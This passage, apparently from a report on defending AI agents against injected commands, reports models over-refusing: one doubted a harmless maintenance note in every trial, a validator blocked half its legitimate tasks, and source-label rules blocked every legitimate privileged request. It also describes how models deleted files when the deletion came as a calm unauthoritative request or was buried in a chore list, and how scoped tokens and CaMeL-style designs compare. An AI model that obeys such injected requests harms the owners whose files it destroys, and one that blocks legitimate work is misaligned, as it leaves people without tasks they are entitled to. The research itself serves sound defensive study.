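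This resistance may still depend on familiar wording, as resistance to role spoofing often does. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a forged record full of official-sounding commands, but it deleted files in 84 per cent of trials when a calm request claimed no authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most rewordings, but obeyed in 69.3 per cent of trials when the deletion was one item in a dull list of chores. Behaviour can also vary under the same model name. Under the same conditions, GPT-4.1 made the call in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the service and in 1 of 126 on another.

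Suspicion also interferes with useful work. When Leong told models to check a record for forgery before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials. The Validator had the same fault with worse consequences, since it blocked half of its legitimate tasks.

Crude rules enforced in code can be even more obstructive. Leong tried one set of rules that judged requests by their source label. The rules reduced the attack success rate from 18.5 per cent to zero, but also blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user or a tool. CaMeL, a more elaborate design that Leong describes, keeps untrusted data from changing the agent's plan and checks permissions at each tool call. Leong expects designs of this kind to face the same problem with unwanted requests that stay within the agent's permissions.

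Tokens limited to one folder interfered much less with legitimate work. The agents completed at least one deletion in 120 of 150 legitimate trials, and most of the failures came from a limit on reply length, not from the gate. With a higher limit, they did so in 144. Induced deletions inside the permitted folder also rose, from 31 to 36 of 42, because a model that works more reliably also carries out more of a stranger's requests.

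The case for code is therefore stronger where an owner can state the limits and a mistake would be serious. Mill Lane Books can enforce its limits on accounts, amounts and duplicate invoices in code, without using a model. But it can't write a rule for every odd invoice that stays within those limits, and a model trained to spot suspicious invoices is useful there. The model should flag these invoices to the owner instead of rejecting them, so that a false alarm leads to a telephone call to Harbour Print and not a late payment.
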